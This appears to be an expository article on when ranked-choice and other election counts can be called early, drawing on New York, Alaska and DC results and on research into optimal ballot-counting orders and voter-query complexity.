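The mayoral race remained undecided. On election night, Eric Adams had 31.7 per cent of the first choices, Maya Wiley 22.2, Kathryn Garcia 19.6 and Andrew Yang 11.7. When officials ran the rounds on the in-person ballots a week later, votes transferred from Yang put Garcia about 400 votes ahead of Wiley, and Garcia then lost to Adams. More than 165,000 ballots were still to be included, so a 400-vote lead gave very little indication of who would meet Adams in the final round.

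Jelvani and Marian found that Adams, Garcia and Wiley could all still win, and that Adams was certain to finish first or second. They also calculated the fewest outstanding ballots each candidate would need to win under the most favourable elimination order. Adams needed none, Garcia 15,776 and Wiley 66,440, which was 40 per cent of the total. These are minimums, so a candidate who reached one could still lose. Adams eventually beat Garcia by about one percentage point, according to The City's *How does ranked choice voting work in New York City* (2023).

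The search can rule out very little when many ballots are missing. In each of seven contests, all in Queens, more than a quarter of the ballots were outstanding and every candidate could still win.

Computing time was rarely a problem. On an ordinary laptop processor, every contest with fewer than eight candidates took under two minutes, and most took less than ten seconds. District 1, which had nine candidates, took 102 seconds, compared with 55 minutes when the program checked every complete order. District 29 also had nine candidates but took 90 minutes, because so many orders were still possible that the program could abandon few of them early.

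### When "only one possible winner" is not quite a guarantee

The search needs the full rankings on the known ballots. New York published only first choices on election night in 2021 and released the rankings weeks later, so nobody outside the elections board could have used the algorithm to announce the 21 winners early.

In seven contests, the program did not finish within two hours, so Jelvani and Marian removed every candidate with less than 5 per cent of the first choices and ran it again. They note that no candidate with so little support has won a ranked-choice election. Two of the 21 results, those for Districts 7 and 27, rely on this record rather than on a proof. In District 7, the outstanding ballots amounted to 17 per cent of those already counted, enough to lift a candidate from just under 5 per cent into serious contention. The result for District 40 is stronger, because the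 program kept all 11 candidates.

Jelvani and Marian also assume that every outstanding ballot is valid and ranks at least one candidate. This could make the list of possible winners too long, but it wouldn't leave anyone out, since void ballots only reduce the number available for top-ups. The minimums are less reliable. Because the calculation has to assign every ballot to a candidate, it may give someone ballots they wouldn't need if some were void, so Wiley's true minimum may have been lower than 66,440.

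Ties are a more serious gap. The algorithm always puts a trailing candidate one vote ahead, so it misses elimination orders that depend on a tie-break. Suppose only one ballot is outstanding in the example with A, B and C. C would need two more votes to pass B, going from 28 to 30, so the algorithm reports B as the only possible winner. But if the last ballot names C, B and C tie at 29, and A wins if B then loses the tie-break. Anyone who uses the algorithm to certify a result should therefore require only enough ballots to create a tie, unless the tie-break rule is known and would save the candidate who is due to be eliminated.

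### Eliminating several candidates at once

New York's official count contains a much simpler test of the same kind. Under *batch elimination*, officials remove several trailing candidates in one round if those candidates could not catch the next one even by pooling all their votes. FairVote's *Explaining Batch Elimination in Ranked Choice Voting Elections* traces the practice to hand counts, where it saved work. (FairVote is an American organisation that campaigns for ranked-choice voting.)

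The Democratic primary for mayor in June 2025 is an example. The figures below come from the NYC Board of Elections' *Official Ranked Choice Rounds* (2025) and show the second round, after officials had removed the write-in votes. The third column adds each candidate's votes to those of every candidate with fewer votes, which gives the most the candidate could have if all those votes transferred to them.

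| Candidate | Votes | With all votes from below | Could pass the next candidate up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zohran Mamdani | 469,755 | | |
| Andrew Cuomo | 387,377 | 601,326 | yes |
| Brad Lander | 120,707 | 213,949 | no |
| Adrienne Adams | 44,359 | 93,242 | no |
| Scott Stringer | 17,894 | 48,883 | yes |
| Six others | 30,989 together | | |

Lander could not pass Cuomo even with every vote from the eight candidates below him, and none of those eight could do better. All nine were therefore certain to be eliminated before Cuomo, and officials removed them together. Of their 213,949 ballots, 103,414 moved to Mamdani, 55,852 to Cuomo, and the rest were exhausted. Mamdani won by 573,169 to 443,229.

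The order in which the nine were eliminated made no difference, because each ballot ended up with whichever of the two finalists its voter had ranked higher. RCVis' *NYC Democratic Mayoral Primary* (2025), a chart of the same election, shows them eliminated one at a time over 11 rounds, with the same winner.

The test has to consider the trailing candidates as a group. The New York City Charter's *Ranked choice voting for certain primary elections* counts a candidate as impossible to elect if they could not pass the next candidate up even with every vote from candidates who have the same number of votes or fewer. Read literally, this wouldn't cover Stringer, who could have passed Adrienne Adams but had no chance of winning because neither of them could pass Cuomo. The board's footnote avoids the problem by comparing the group's combined votes with those of the candidate just ahead of it.

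The charter also forbids a batch elimination that would leave only one candidate. If nobody has a majority of first choices, the rounds continue until two candidates remain, and the one with more votes wins.

Batch elimination treats every later choice on ballots for trailing candidates as unknown, even though officials can already see those choices. It therefore needs only one round's totals, and anyone can check it by addition. But it assumes that all the ballots are in. Multnomah County Elections Division's *Batch Elimination in Multnomah County Ranked Choice Voting Contests* (2026) adds that the method is incompatible with counts that elect several winners, such as those for Portland's city council.

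### Adding the outstanding ballots

To use the same test before the count is complete, we add the number of outstanding ballots to the trailing group's total. If the sum is still smaller than the next candidate's total, every candidate in the group is certain to be eliminated.

A preliminary count in RCVis' *New York City Mayor (2025 Democratic Primary)* (2025) gave Mamdani 446,163 first choices and Cuomo 374,818. Based on their percentages, the other candidates had about 206,000 combined. According to the minutes in the NYC Board of Elections' *Meeting of the Commissioners of Elections in the City of New York* (2025), the board had received about 68,400 affidavit ballots and 84,350 mail ballots by July 1. Many of the mail ballots were already in the count, but even if none had been, and Lander had received all the affidavit and mail ballots plus every other trailing candidate's votes through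 transfers, he would have had about 359,000 votes, fewer than Cuomo. So unless more ballots arrived later, Mamdani and Cuomo were already certain to be the final two.

Once the final two candidates are certain, each new ballot can change the lead between them by at most one vote. Mamdani won the official count by 129,940 votes, and that count included about 45,000 more ballots than the preliminary one. He must therefore have led the preliminary count by at least about 85,000 votes, so the 45,000 ballots still to come could not have changed the winner.

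The board published first choices on election night, June 24, and Cuomo conceded that evening. The first ranked-choice tally came out a week later, at noon on July 1. WABC's *NYC primary election* (2025) reported that the tally would cover in-person ballots and the mail ballots processed by election day, with updates every Tuesday. But at its meeting that afternoon, the board said the next release would come on July 15, when it also hoped to certify the election. The official rounds are dated July 22.

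The charter lets the board publish either first choices or complete rounds as its unofficial tally, so the week's delay was the board's decision. FairVote's *Once again, ranked choice voting improved New York City elections* says that most cities publish preliminary rounds within 24 hours and that the calculation takes seconds.

Candidates can also claim victory too early on the basis of preliminary rounds. After the July 1 tally, Phil Wong led Paul Pogozelski by 235 votes in Council District 30, with more than 1,000 ballots outstanding. Queens Eagle's *Queens Council races clear up after new vote count* quotes Wong as saying, "I believe I can safely declare victory". He may have been right about his chances, but the result was not yet settled.

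### November 2026

Alaska held three statewide ranked-choice contests on November 3, 2026. On election night, it published its *cast vote record*, an anonymous file of how each voter ranked the candidates. New York withheld this information in 2021. Alaska's file was far from complete, because the state accepts absentee ballots for up to 15 days after the election.

Huang used the file to run unofficial rounds for FairVote (*Preliminary ranked choice voting results in Alaska's 2026 elections*, 2026). The final results are from Huang's *Results in Alaska's 2026 ranked choice voting elections* (2026).

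| Contest | First choices in the early file | Rounds run on the early file | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | Kreiss-Tomkins 48.5% | Kreiss-Tomkins 55–45 | Kreiss-Tomkins won with 51.0% of first choices |
| US House | Begich 50.3% | Begich 54–46 | Begich had 47.5% of first choices and won 51.35–48.65 after transfers |
| US Senate | Sullivan 48.9% | Sullivan 51–49 | Peltola won with just over 50% of first choices |

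The early rounds showed the wrong winner in the Senate race. In the other two races, they showed the right winner but incorrectly indicated whether a majority of first choices would decide the contest.

The Senate result depended partly on which ballots were in the file. The file contained about 203,000 ballots, but the state had reported first choices for about 215,000, and Mary Peltola led Dan Sullivan in that larger group. Huang warned about this when publishing the tally and said the change in the margin after transfers, about half a point, was more informative than the lead.

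About 215,000 ballots had been counted, three quarters of the expected total, which left roughly 72,000 to come. The largest lead in the table, 55 to 45 in the race for governor, was no more than about 20,000 votes, so none of the three contests was settled. It was also unclear whether they would need transfers. Winger (2026), in *Ranked Choice Will Determine Winners in All Three Statewide Alaska Races*, concluded on November 4 that they would, because nobody had reached 50 per cent. Late ballots then gave candidates in two of the races a majority, so those races needed no transfers.

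Two days later, FairVote published *How will remaining ballots affect Alaska's statewide elections?*, with charts that Huang (2026) describes. Readers could use sliders to change the share of ballots still to come, the first choices on them and the later choices of people who had voted for minor candidates. But a leader who wins under the few settings a reader tries might lose under others, so proving that the leader is safe takes a search like Jelvani and Marian's.

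By November 11, Peltola led by 4,250 first choices with about 46,000 ballots left. Hammerslough (2026), in *I thought ranked-choice voting would decide Alaska's Senate race. I was wrong*, used the split in earlier batches to forecast that she would very likely win.

Washington, DC, used ranked-choice voting in a general election for the first time that month. It published official preliminary round-by-round results and updated them as the count went on. *Results from Washington, DC's ranked choice voting general election* (Reisman 2026) lists six contests that went to transfers and marks all the figures as subject to change. In one race for a neighbourhood commission, the leader had 30 per cent of the first choices and, after transfers, 50 per cent of the vote after rounding. The final round was so close that a few late ballots could change the winner even without changing who was eliminated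 first.

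## Which ballot to count next

Once all the ballots are in the box, the order in which a clerk opens them affects how soon the winner is certain, but not who wins. Some ballots may take longer to open than others. The aim is to be certain of the winner in as little time as possible.

In the worst case, the clerk has to count every ballot, whatever the order. With n ballots and a quota of k yes votes, the first n − 1 ballots may contain k − 1 yes votes and n − k no votes, so the last ballot decides the outcome. Orders therefore differ only in the average number of ballots the clerk has to count.

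### The average for a majority

Suppose n = 2m − 1 voters each choose A or B with equal probability, independently of one another. The first candidate to reach m votes has won. On average, the clerk has to open

2m(1 − C(2m, m)/4^m)

ballots, where C(2m, m) is the number of ways to choose m things out of 2m. With seven voters, m is 4 and the average is 8 × (1 − 70/256), or about 5.8. With 101 voters it is about 94.

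To derive the formula, let L be the loser's votes when the winner reaches m. The clerk has opened m + L ballots and the winner leads by m − L, so the number opened is 2m minus the lead. Suppose the clerk goes on to 2m ballots, one more than there are. That leaves m − L to open, so the loser can at best draw level. Each further ballot is as likely to widen the lead as to narrow it, so the average lead stays the same. The average lead when the winner reaches m therefore equals the average gap between heads and tails in 2m tosses of a fair coin, which is 2m × C(2m, m)/4^m.

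Li, Wu and Yang (2024) derive an equivalent formula in *Average-Case Deterministic Query Complexity of Boolean Functions with Fixed Weight* and show that the saving grows only in proportion to the square root of n. With 10,001 voters, the clerk can leave about 79 ballots unopened, less than 1 per cent. The order makes no difference here because the clerk cannot tell the ballots apart before opening them.

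Other rules can let the clerk skip far more ballots. If a single no defeats a motion and every vote is equally likely to be yes or no, the clerk opens fewer than two ballots on average, however many voters there are. But Li and colleagues prove that parity, where the result depends on whether the number of yes votes is odd or even, is the only rule that takes all n ballots on average.

### What a clear lead saves

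Most elections have a favourite. Suppose the clerk opens N ballots in random order, and let D be the difference between the vote shares of the top two candidates. If they have 45 and 35 per cent, D is 0.1. After a fraction x of the ballots, the leader is ahead by about xDN votes, and (1 − x)N ballots are outstanding. The runner-up can no longer catch up once xD is at least 1 − x, which happens at about

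x = 1/(1 + D).

The clerk saves the remaining fraction, D/(1 + D), which is always a little less than the lead. A lead of two percentage points saves about 2 per cent of the work, and a lead of ten points saves about 9 per cent. The closest elections, where people are most impatient for a result, need almost a full count.

With two candidates and n = 2m − 1 ballots, we can also work out the average number of ballots counted exactly. The count ends at the winner's mth ballot. If the winner has a ballots, they divide the loser's ballots into a + 1 stretches, which have the same average length when the order is random. The winner's mth ballot therefore comes at position m(n + 1)/(a + 1) on average. The table gives the results for 101 ballots.

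| Final result | Average number opened | 101/(1 + D) |
|---|---|---|
| 51–50 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 56–45 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| 61–40 | 83.9 | 83.6 |
| 76–25 | 67.6 | 67.1 |
| 101–0 | 51.0 | 50.5 |

Li and Li (2026), in *From Discovery to Decision*, prove the 1/(1 + D) law for plurality with any number of candidates. They study votes among answers from AI models and treat each vote as an independent draw with the same odds. As the number of votes grows, the runner-up is the only rival that affects the stopping point, and if two candidates share the best odds, the saving shrinks to zero. They also work out how much the stopping point varies. With 10,000 votes and odds of 55 to 45, the count ends at around ballot 9,091, with a standard deviation of about 86. It can never end before half the ballots have been counted, because the leader's margin cannot exceed the number of ballots counted.

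These averages assume a random order, but real ballots often arrive in batches from one district or one voting method. A clerk who happened to open the winner's ballots first would finish the 56–45 count after 51 ballots instead of about 91. Some advance knowledge of how the ballots are likely to be marked can therefore reduce the number that must be counted.

### The best order for two candidates

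Suppose a company's n shareholders send their votes in signed envelopes, and the clerk has a good idea of how each one votes. Vote i costs cᵢ to open and goes to A with probability pᵢ, independently of the others. A needs k votes to win, and B needs n − k + 1 to stop A. In the early 1980s, Salloum and Breuer, and independently Ben-Dov, found the order of opening the envelopes that decides the vote at the lowest expected cost.

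In an easier version of the task, the clerk already knows that A has won and only has to prove it by finding k votes for A. The best order is then by cost divided by probability, c/p, lowest first. To see why, suppose A needs one more vote and the clerk has to choose between votes 1 and 2. Opening vote 1 first costs c₁ + (1 − p₁)c₂ on average, and opening vote 2 first costs c₂ + (1 − p₂)c₁. The first amount is smaller exactly when c₁/p₁ is smaller than c₂/p₂. To prove that B has won, the clerk would rank the votes by c/(1 − p) instead.

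In reality the clerk doesn't know which list to use. But any proof that A has won needs at least k votes, so a clerk who follows A's list will always open its first k. A clerk who follows B's list will open its first n − k + 1 for the same reason. The two groups have n + 1 entries in total, but there are only n votes, so at least one vote is in both. The clerk would have to open that vote whoever has won, and can safely open it now. The clerk then updates the number of votes each side still needs and repeats this with the remaining votes.

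Nielsen, Rohwedder and Schewior (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Evaluation of k-of-n Functions*, set out this argument. (The review by Ünlüyurt attaches the two lengths to the wrong lists. For a majority of an odd number of votes the lengths are equal and the slip does no harm, but for a motion that needs every vote it gives the wrong order.)

Take three votes that cost the same to open and go to A with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Two votes win. A's list starts with the 0.9 and 0.6 votes, and B's list starts with the 0.2 and 0.6 votes, so the clerk opens the 0.6 vote first. If it is for A, the clerk opens the 0.9 vote next and needs the third vote with probability 0.1. If it is for B, the clerk opens the 0.2 vote next and needs the third with probability 0.2. The expected number of openings is

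2 + 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 2.14.

It may seem natural to start with the most predictable vote, but that is worse, even if the clerk makes the best choice afterwards:

| Vote opened first | Expected openings |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.38 |
| 0.6 | 2.14 |
| 0.2 | 2.50 |

The 0.6 vote is the hardest to predict, and after seeing it, the clerk knows which of the other two is more likely to finish the count.

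If the clerk must fix the order in advance, it is best to open the 0.9 and 0.6 votes first, and the 0.2 vote only if those two disagree. They disagree with probability 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42, so the clerk opens 2.42 votes on average. Choosing the second vote after seeing the first lowers that average by 0.28.

### More than two candidates

Nobody knows a similarly simple optimal order for three or more candidates. Researchers instead look for methods with a guaranteed *approximation factor*. A method with a factor of 4 has an expected cost at most four times the lowest possible. *Quickly Determining Who Won an Election* (Hellerstein, Liu and Schewior, 2024) gives the first methods whose factor does not grow with the number of candidates.

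The first case is absolute majority, where the winner needs more than half of all the votes and there may be no winner. The clerk could take one candidate at a time, treat all the others as a single opponent, and use the two-candidate method to determine whether that candidate has won. But with d candidates, this could take up to d times as much work as the best strategy.

In the method of Hellerstein and colleagues, the clerk first opens the cheapest votes until at most two candidates can still win. The clerk then uses the two-candidate method to check whether one of them has won and, if not, whether the other has.

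To see why the first phase doesn't open too many votes, we can rank the candidates by how many more votes for other people it would take to rule each one out, and call the second-largest of these numbers r. When a count is finished, at most one candidate is still in the running, so even the best strategy has to open at least r more votes.

Any 2r votes are enough to end the phase. Every vote counts against at least one of any two candidates other than the hardest to rule out. Since r votes against either candidate are enough to rule that candidate out, 2r votes must rule out at least one of the two. At most one other candidate can therefore survive alongside the hardest.

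Because the clerk opens the cheapest votes in the first phase, that phase costs at most twice as much as the best strategy. Each of the two checks in the second phase costs no more on average than the best strategy, which has to settle the same question. The total cost is therefore, on average, at most 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 times that of the best strategy.

Under relative majority, the winner only needs more votes than every other candidate. A vote for the leader now both extends the lead and leaves one fewer ballot for the rivals. The best strategy may find such votes while the cheapest-first phase opens less useful ones, so the bound on the first phase rises from two to four times the best cost. Checking whether one of the last two candidates is ahead of the other costs up to three times the best cost. If that candidate hasn't won, the clerk still has to distinguish a win for the other from a tie,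 which adds at most the best cost once more. The total is at most eight times the best cost.

Opening the cheapest votes first does not work as a complete method. Suppose there are two candidates and 101 votes:

- Fifty votes are almost certainly for A and cost almost nothing to open.
- Fifty are almost certainly for B and take just under a minute each.
- One is almost certainly for A and takes a full minute.

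A clerk who always opens the vote that is quickest to open will almost certainly open all 101, which takes about 51 minutes. Opening the fifty quick votes and then the slowest one would almost certainly settle the result in about a minute. Only two candidates can win from the start, so the two-phase method goes straight to its second phase and avoids the clerk's mistake.

The factors of 4 and 8 are upper bounds, and the usual factor may be much lower. Hellerstein and colleagues see no reason to think these bounds are the best possible, and they leave open whether finding the exact optimum is NP-hard. They also give versions for absolute majority in which the clerk revises the order only a few times. The factor is 6 if the clerk uses three lists, drawing up each one after finishing with the one before, and 10 if the clerk uses two.

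### Fixing the order in advance

An *adaptive order* lets the clerk choose which ballot to count next after seeing the previous ones. A *fixed order* is a single list that the clerk follows until the result is settled. A fixed order is easier to publish and to share among several counters, but it can take longer. The *adaptivity gap* of a rule is the largest possible ratio of the best fixed order's expected counting time to the best adaptive order's.

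For a motion that needs at least k of n votes, the gap is exactly 1.5 when all votes take the same effort to open. Suppose 50 of 101 votes are sure to be for A, 50 are sure to be for B, and one is equally likely to go either way. Even the predictable votes must be opened before they count. A clerk with an adaptive order opens the uncertain vote first and then 50 votes for the side it favours, 51 in total. A clerk with a fixed order has to guess which side to list first, and opens 51 votes if the guess is right and 101 if it is wrong, an average of 76.

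Nielsen and colleagues prove that the gap is exactly 2 when costs are unequal. Their example has a very large number of uncertain votes that cost nothing to open, and t sure votes for each side that cost one unit each. If the uncertain votes don't settle the result, the winning side still needs between 1 and t of its sure votes, with each number about equally likely. An adaptive clerk opens only those sure votes, at an average cost of (t + 1)/2. A fixed order has to mix the two sides' votes, so its average cost is (2t + 1)/2. With t = 50, these averages are 25.5 and 50.5.

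A fixed order that alternates between votes from A's list and B's list, keeping the amount spent on each roughly equal, comes within a factor of 2 of the best adaptive order. For equal costs, Nielsen and colleagues also give a *polynomial-time approximation scheme*, which finds a fixed order as close to the best fixed order as the user wants, say within 1 per cent. Its running time is polynomial for any chosen accuracy. Nobody has yet shown whether finding the best fixed order is NP-hard.

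Duman Keles, Hellerstein and colleagues (2025), in *An Exact Algorithm for the Unanimous Vote Problem*, solve a related problem exactly. The clerk wants to know whether the votes are all yes, all no or mixed, and can stop after seeing one yes and one no. A natural rule for ordering the ballots is to put next the one most likely to end the count at that point. On average, this opens at most one more ballot than the best fixed order. The best order departs from the rule in at most one predictable position, so a computer can try every ballot there and keep the order that opens the fewest on average. For n ballots, the calculation takes time proportional to n log n.

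Adapting is simple in this problem. After a yes, the clerk opens the vote most likely to be no, and after a no, the vote most likely to be yes. Duman Keles and colleagues prove that the gap approaches 1.2 for large n. Their example has one certain no and many votes that are equally likely to be yes or no. An adaptive clerk opens one of the uncertain votes first. If it is yes, the clerk opens the certain no next and finishes after two votes. If it is no, finding a yes takes two more votes on average, or three in total. This averages 2.5 votes, while the best fixed order averages 3.

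More generally, the gap stays below a constant for every symmetric rule. In *Two 6-approximation Algorithms for the Stochastic Score Classification Problem*, Liu (2022) builds a fixed order by alternating among lists ranked by c/p, c/(1 − p) and cost alone, and proves that this order costs at most six times as much as the best adaptive one. The gap also stays below a constant for weighted votes with a quota.

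For logical formulas in general, a fixed order can be far worse than an adaptive one. Suppose there are 100 committees of 100 members each, and a proposal passes if any committee supports it unanimously. Each chair says yes with probability 0.01, and the other members are almost certain to say yes. An adaptive clerk opens the chairs' votes until one is yes, then opens the rest of that committee's votes. A fixed list cannot depend on which chair said yes, so a clerk following one may have to open votes from many committees whose chairs have already said no. The adaptive clerk opens about 126 votes on average, while the best fixed order takes about 2,700.

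*Adaptivity Gaps for the Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation Problem* (Hellerstein, Kletenik and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar construction to show that the gap can grow at least as fast as the square root of n. If the same voter can belong to several committees, and a group can require some members to vote no, the gap can be close to n. It never exceeds n, because opening votes in order of increasing cost is always within a factor of n of the best strategy.

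| Rule | Costs and chances | Adaptivity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Are all votes the same? | equal costs | 1.2 for large n |
| At least k of n | equal costs | 1.5 |
| At least k of n | any | 2 |
| Any symmetric rule | equal costs | between 1.5 and 2 |
| Any symmetric rule | any | at most 6 |
| One unanimous group is enough, no shared voters | equal costs, even chances | grows like log n |
| One unanimous group is enough, no shared voters | equal costs | at least on the order of √n |
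| One group with the required votes is enough, voters may be shared | equal costs, even chances | at least on the order of n/log n |

### When votes are correlated

The methods above treat votes as independent, but members of a party or a family often vote alike. The test for when to stop remains valid because it accounts for every possible combination of uncounted votes, but the methods may choose a poor order for counting them.

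For example, suppose 99 members belong to three parties of 33, each party votes as a bloc, and each bloc is equally likely to support or oppose a motion. Each vote on its own is then equally likely to go either way. If the votes were independent, we would have to open about 92 on average to know the result, whatever order we chose. But because the parties vote as blocs, opening the votes party by party decides the result after 50 votes if the first two parties agree and after 83 if they don't, an average of 66.5.

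A clerk who knows about the blocs can do much better by first opening one vote from each of two parties. If they agree, the clerk continues with those two parties and reaches a majority after 50 votes. If they disagree, a vote from the third party shows which side has the majority, and the clerk finishes after 51. The average is 50.5. The clerk still opens a majority of the votes, so the result is correct even if some members vote against their party.

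Finding a good order is much harder when any pattern of correlation is possible. Ünlüyurt reports that the problem is NP-complete even for a motion that passes with a single yes. *Stochastic Function Certification with Correlations* (Ghuge, Moondra and Singh, 2026) cites a proof that, for a motion that needs k of n votes, the gap between fixed and adaptive orders can grow like a power of n instead of being at most 2. The cited work also shows that no adaptive method can guarantee a factor that grows more slowly than n^0.16 if it can look up only a polynomial number of probabilities.

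Ghuge and colleagues find a fixed order that costs at most 4.642 times as much as the best fixed order, whatever the correlations, but even the best fixed order may be far worse than an adaptive one. They get better adaptive results when they know where the correlation comes from. In one model, each test is positive if at least one of two independent hidden causes is present. An adaptive method can then find k positive tests at an expected cost that is at most on the order of log k times the best possible.

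### When the probabilities are wrong

A wrong probability can make the count longer but cannot produce the wrong winner. In the example with three votes, suppose the clerk gives one vote a 0.2 chance of going to A when the chance is really 0.8. The clerk still opens the 0.6 vote first and, if it is for B, opens the misjudged vote next. This takes 2.38 openings on average. With the right probabilities, the clerk would have opened the 0.8 vote first and needed 2.20 on average.

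In a simple majority vote where every ballot takes the same effort to count, even the worst counting order takes less than twice as much effort as the best, because proving the result always requires counting more than half the ballots. The order can matter more when the quota is very low or very high, or when some ballots take much more effort to count than others.

In *Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing*, Tan and Nagarajan (2026) assume that the clerk knows only a range for each probability, such as 0.5 to 0.7. They look for the fixed order with the lowest expected cost under the least favourable probabilities in those ranges. When all ballots cost the same to count, their method finds an order whose expected cost under those conditions is at most twice the lowest possible for a fixed order.

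The method works because one of the two outcomes always takes at least half the votes to prove, so planning only for the other can at most double the number of ballots counted. If a motion needs no more than half the votes to pass, the clerk plans for a yes and ranks the votes by the lower end of their ranges, highest first. A vote with a range of 0.5 to 0.6 then comes before one with a range of 0.3 to 0.9, although the second has the higher midpoint.

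When costs are unequal, Tan and Nagarajan's guarantee requires every probability to lie between some ε and 1 − ε, and its factor grows in proportion to 1/√ε. The guarantee is therefore weakest when some votes may be almost certain. For example, the bound for ε = 0.01 is five times the bound for ε = 0.25.

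## Which question to ask voters next

Voters have to put effort into ranking the candidates, whereas opening a ballot takes a clerk's time. Until there is a necessary winner, an organiser who questions voters step by step has to choose whom to ask next and what to ask.

The smallest question is a pairwise comparison, such as whether the voter prefers a to b. A *next-best* question asks for the voter's favourite among the candidates they have not yet named. The largest question asks for a full ranking. Ten candidates can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, and 21 yes-or-no answers can distinguish only about 2.1 million of them, so every method needs at least 22 comparisons for some voters. Nine next-best questions are always enough, but each is harder to answer than a comparison.

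Asking voters for full rankings can make it easier to tell when to stop. Under Copeland's rule, for example, this is hard to tell from scattered comparisons. But voters may spend most of their effort ordering candidates who had no chance of winning.

### A next-best count, round by round

Suppose five voters choose among five candidates under Borda, with 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the five places. The organiser does not know these rankings:

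| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | a, b, c, d, e |
| 3 and 4 | b, a, c, d, e |
| 5 | c, d, e, a, b |

In each round, the organiser asks voters for their next favourite. A candidate gets their lowest possible total if every voter who has not yet named them ranks them last, and their highest if every such voter names them next.

| After | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 8–17 | 8–17 | 4–16 | 0–15 | 0–15 |
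| Round 2 | 14–16 | 14–16 | 4–12 | 3–11 | 0–10 |
| Voter 5's third answer | 14–15 | 14–15 | 4–12 | 3–11 | 2–10 |
| Voter 5's fourth answer | 15 | 14 | 4–12 | 3–11 | 2–10 |

After round 2, only a and b can still win. Voters 1 to 4 have already placed both, so their remaining answers can't change the result, and the organiser questions only voter 5. The count ends after 12 questions. Full rankings would have taken 20, since each voter's last place follows from their other answers.

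Calculating the lowest and highest totals separately is safe here because a voter who has named neither of two candidates may still put one next and the other last, so one candidate can get its highest total while the other gets its lowest. The same method made Konczak and Lang's 2005 test inexact for scattered comparisons.

A pairwise comparison would have been quicker at the end. After round 2, a and b have 14 points each from the first four voters, so the organiser could have asked voter 5 which of the two they prefer and finished after 11 questions.

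In *Practical Voting Rules with Partial Information*, Kalech, Kraus and colleagues (2011) tested a method that asks all voters for their first choices, then their second choices, and so on until the winner is certain. It cut communication by about half on simulated and real data. A greedy variant cut it by up to 90 per cent but could not guarantee finding the true winner, though the candidate it chose came close in the experiments.

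Asking every voter in every round doesn't save many questions when a few voters rank the leading candidates low. In the example, this approach could have taken all 20 questions, because only voter 5's fourth answer separates a from b.

### How much voters have to reveal

Under some voting rules, even the best choice of questions saves little. The *communication complexity* of a rule is the number of bits, or yes-or-no answers, that voters must send in the worst case under the best possible method. Conitzer and Sandholm (2004) worked it out for most common rules in *Communication Complexity of Common Voting Rules*, but did not fully settle it for the single transferable vote. De Panafieu, Durand and Lang (2026) did so in *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting*. The table shows how communication complexity grows with the number of voters, n, and candidates, m, ignoring constant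 factors.

| Rule | Bits in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Plurality, plurality with runoff | n log m |
| Single transferable vote | n (log m)² |
| Bucklin, voting trees | nm |
| Borda, Copeland, ranked pairs | nm log m |

Sending full rankings also takes on the order of nm log m bits, so under the rules in the last row, no method can reduce communication by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

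For the single transferable vote, the best method follows the count. The organiser first asks all voters for their favourite candidate. Each round, the organiser eliminates the weakest candidate and asks only that candidate's supporters for their favourite among those still in the race. With j candidates left, the weakest has at most n/j of the n voters as supporters. For 1,000 voters and 16 candidates, this adds up to at most 1,000 first answers and about 1,880 later ones, or fewer than three per voter, compared with 15 for a full ranking.

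De Panafieu and colleagues use a *fooling set* to prove that no method can do much better. A fooling set is a collection of profiles with the same winner, in which any two can be mixed, taking each voter's ballot from one or the other, to give a profile with a different winner. If two profiles in the set led to the same questions and answers, this mixture would too, and the method would announce the wrong winner for it. So every profile in the set needs its own sequence of answers.

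The smallest example has six voters. Two rank the candidates A > C > B, two rank them B > C > A, one ranks them C > A > B and one ranks them C > B > A. If ties favour A over B and B over C, then A wins. The 180 ways to assign these ballots to the voters form a fooling set, so the voters must send at least eight bits in the worst case. If one of the B > C > A voters switches to C > A > B, for instance, B goes out first and C wins.

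The burden falls to n log m when the candidates lie on a known line and every voter's support declines with distance on either side of their favourite. In that case, a voter only has to say after an elimination whether their next choice is to the left or the right. De Panafieu and colleagues recommend the method for small online votes but consider it unrealistic for large political elections, because voters have to stay connected or come back when asked.

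Accepting an approximate winner can also save bits. In *Communication Complexity of Approximating Voting Rules*, Service and Adams (2012) divide each ranking into equal segments and have voters report only which segment each candidate is in. With 40 segments, the chosen candidate always has at least 90 per cent of the true winner's Borda points. Reporting a segment takes six bits per candidate on each ballot, whereas reporting an exact place among 1,000 candidates takes ten.

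### Comparing with the best choice in hindsight

A worst-case limit is not very informative about an election that a few well-chosen questions could decide. In *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions*, Shah and Yu (2026) therefore compare the number of questions a method asks with the fewest next-best questions that could have proved the result in the same election. The largest possible ratio between the two numbers is the method's *competitive ratio*.

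Their certificates must settle every winner, including ties. Knowing that a will at least tie is not enough if b might share the win. In the example with five voters, the shortest certificate has ten answers: one each from voters 1 and 2, two each from voters 3 and 4, and four from voter 5. With these answers, a has 15 points, and b and c can have at most 14. The method in the example asked 12 questions, a ratio of 1.2.

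Under plurality, asking everyone for their first choice has a competitive ratio of 2, because even the shortest certificate needs answers from at least half the voters. No method has a lower ratio, because an organiser may hear from equal numbers of supporters on both sides until almost the end.

For k-approval with k ≥ 2, the best possible ratio is k. Suppose almost everyone ranks a first and b in place k, and b misses the top k on one more ballot than a does. Someone who already knew the ballots could prove that a wins with about one question per voter, plus a few ballots that show a's rivals missing the top k. An organiser who doesn't know which ballots those are may have to ask every voter for k names.

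### Leaving out voters who no longer matter

The method used in the example is Shah and Yu's *LevelPruning*. After each round, it

1. computes every candidate's lowest and highest possible totals,
2. drops each candidate whose highest total is below somebody else's lowest, and
3. stops questioning voters who have named all the remaining candidates.

Under Borda, the competitive ratio can be about m/2 without the third step. Adding that step keeps the ratio from growing faster than m^(2/3), though Shah and Yu also found elections in which it still grows like √m.

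A second method, *MultiscaleScore*, guarantees that the ratio never grows faster than √m. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6-Sol derived this result from an earlier version of the paper. A candidate's Borda total depends only on their average place, because an average place of g gives n(m − g) points. The method uses this to search for a candidate with an average place of 1 or better, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to about √m.

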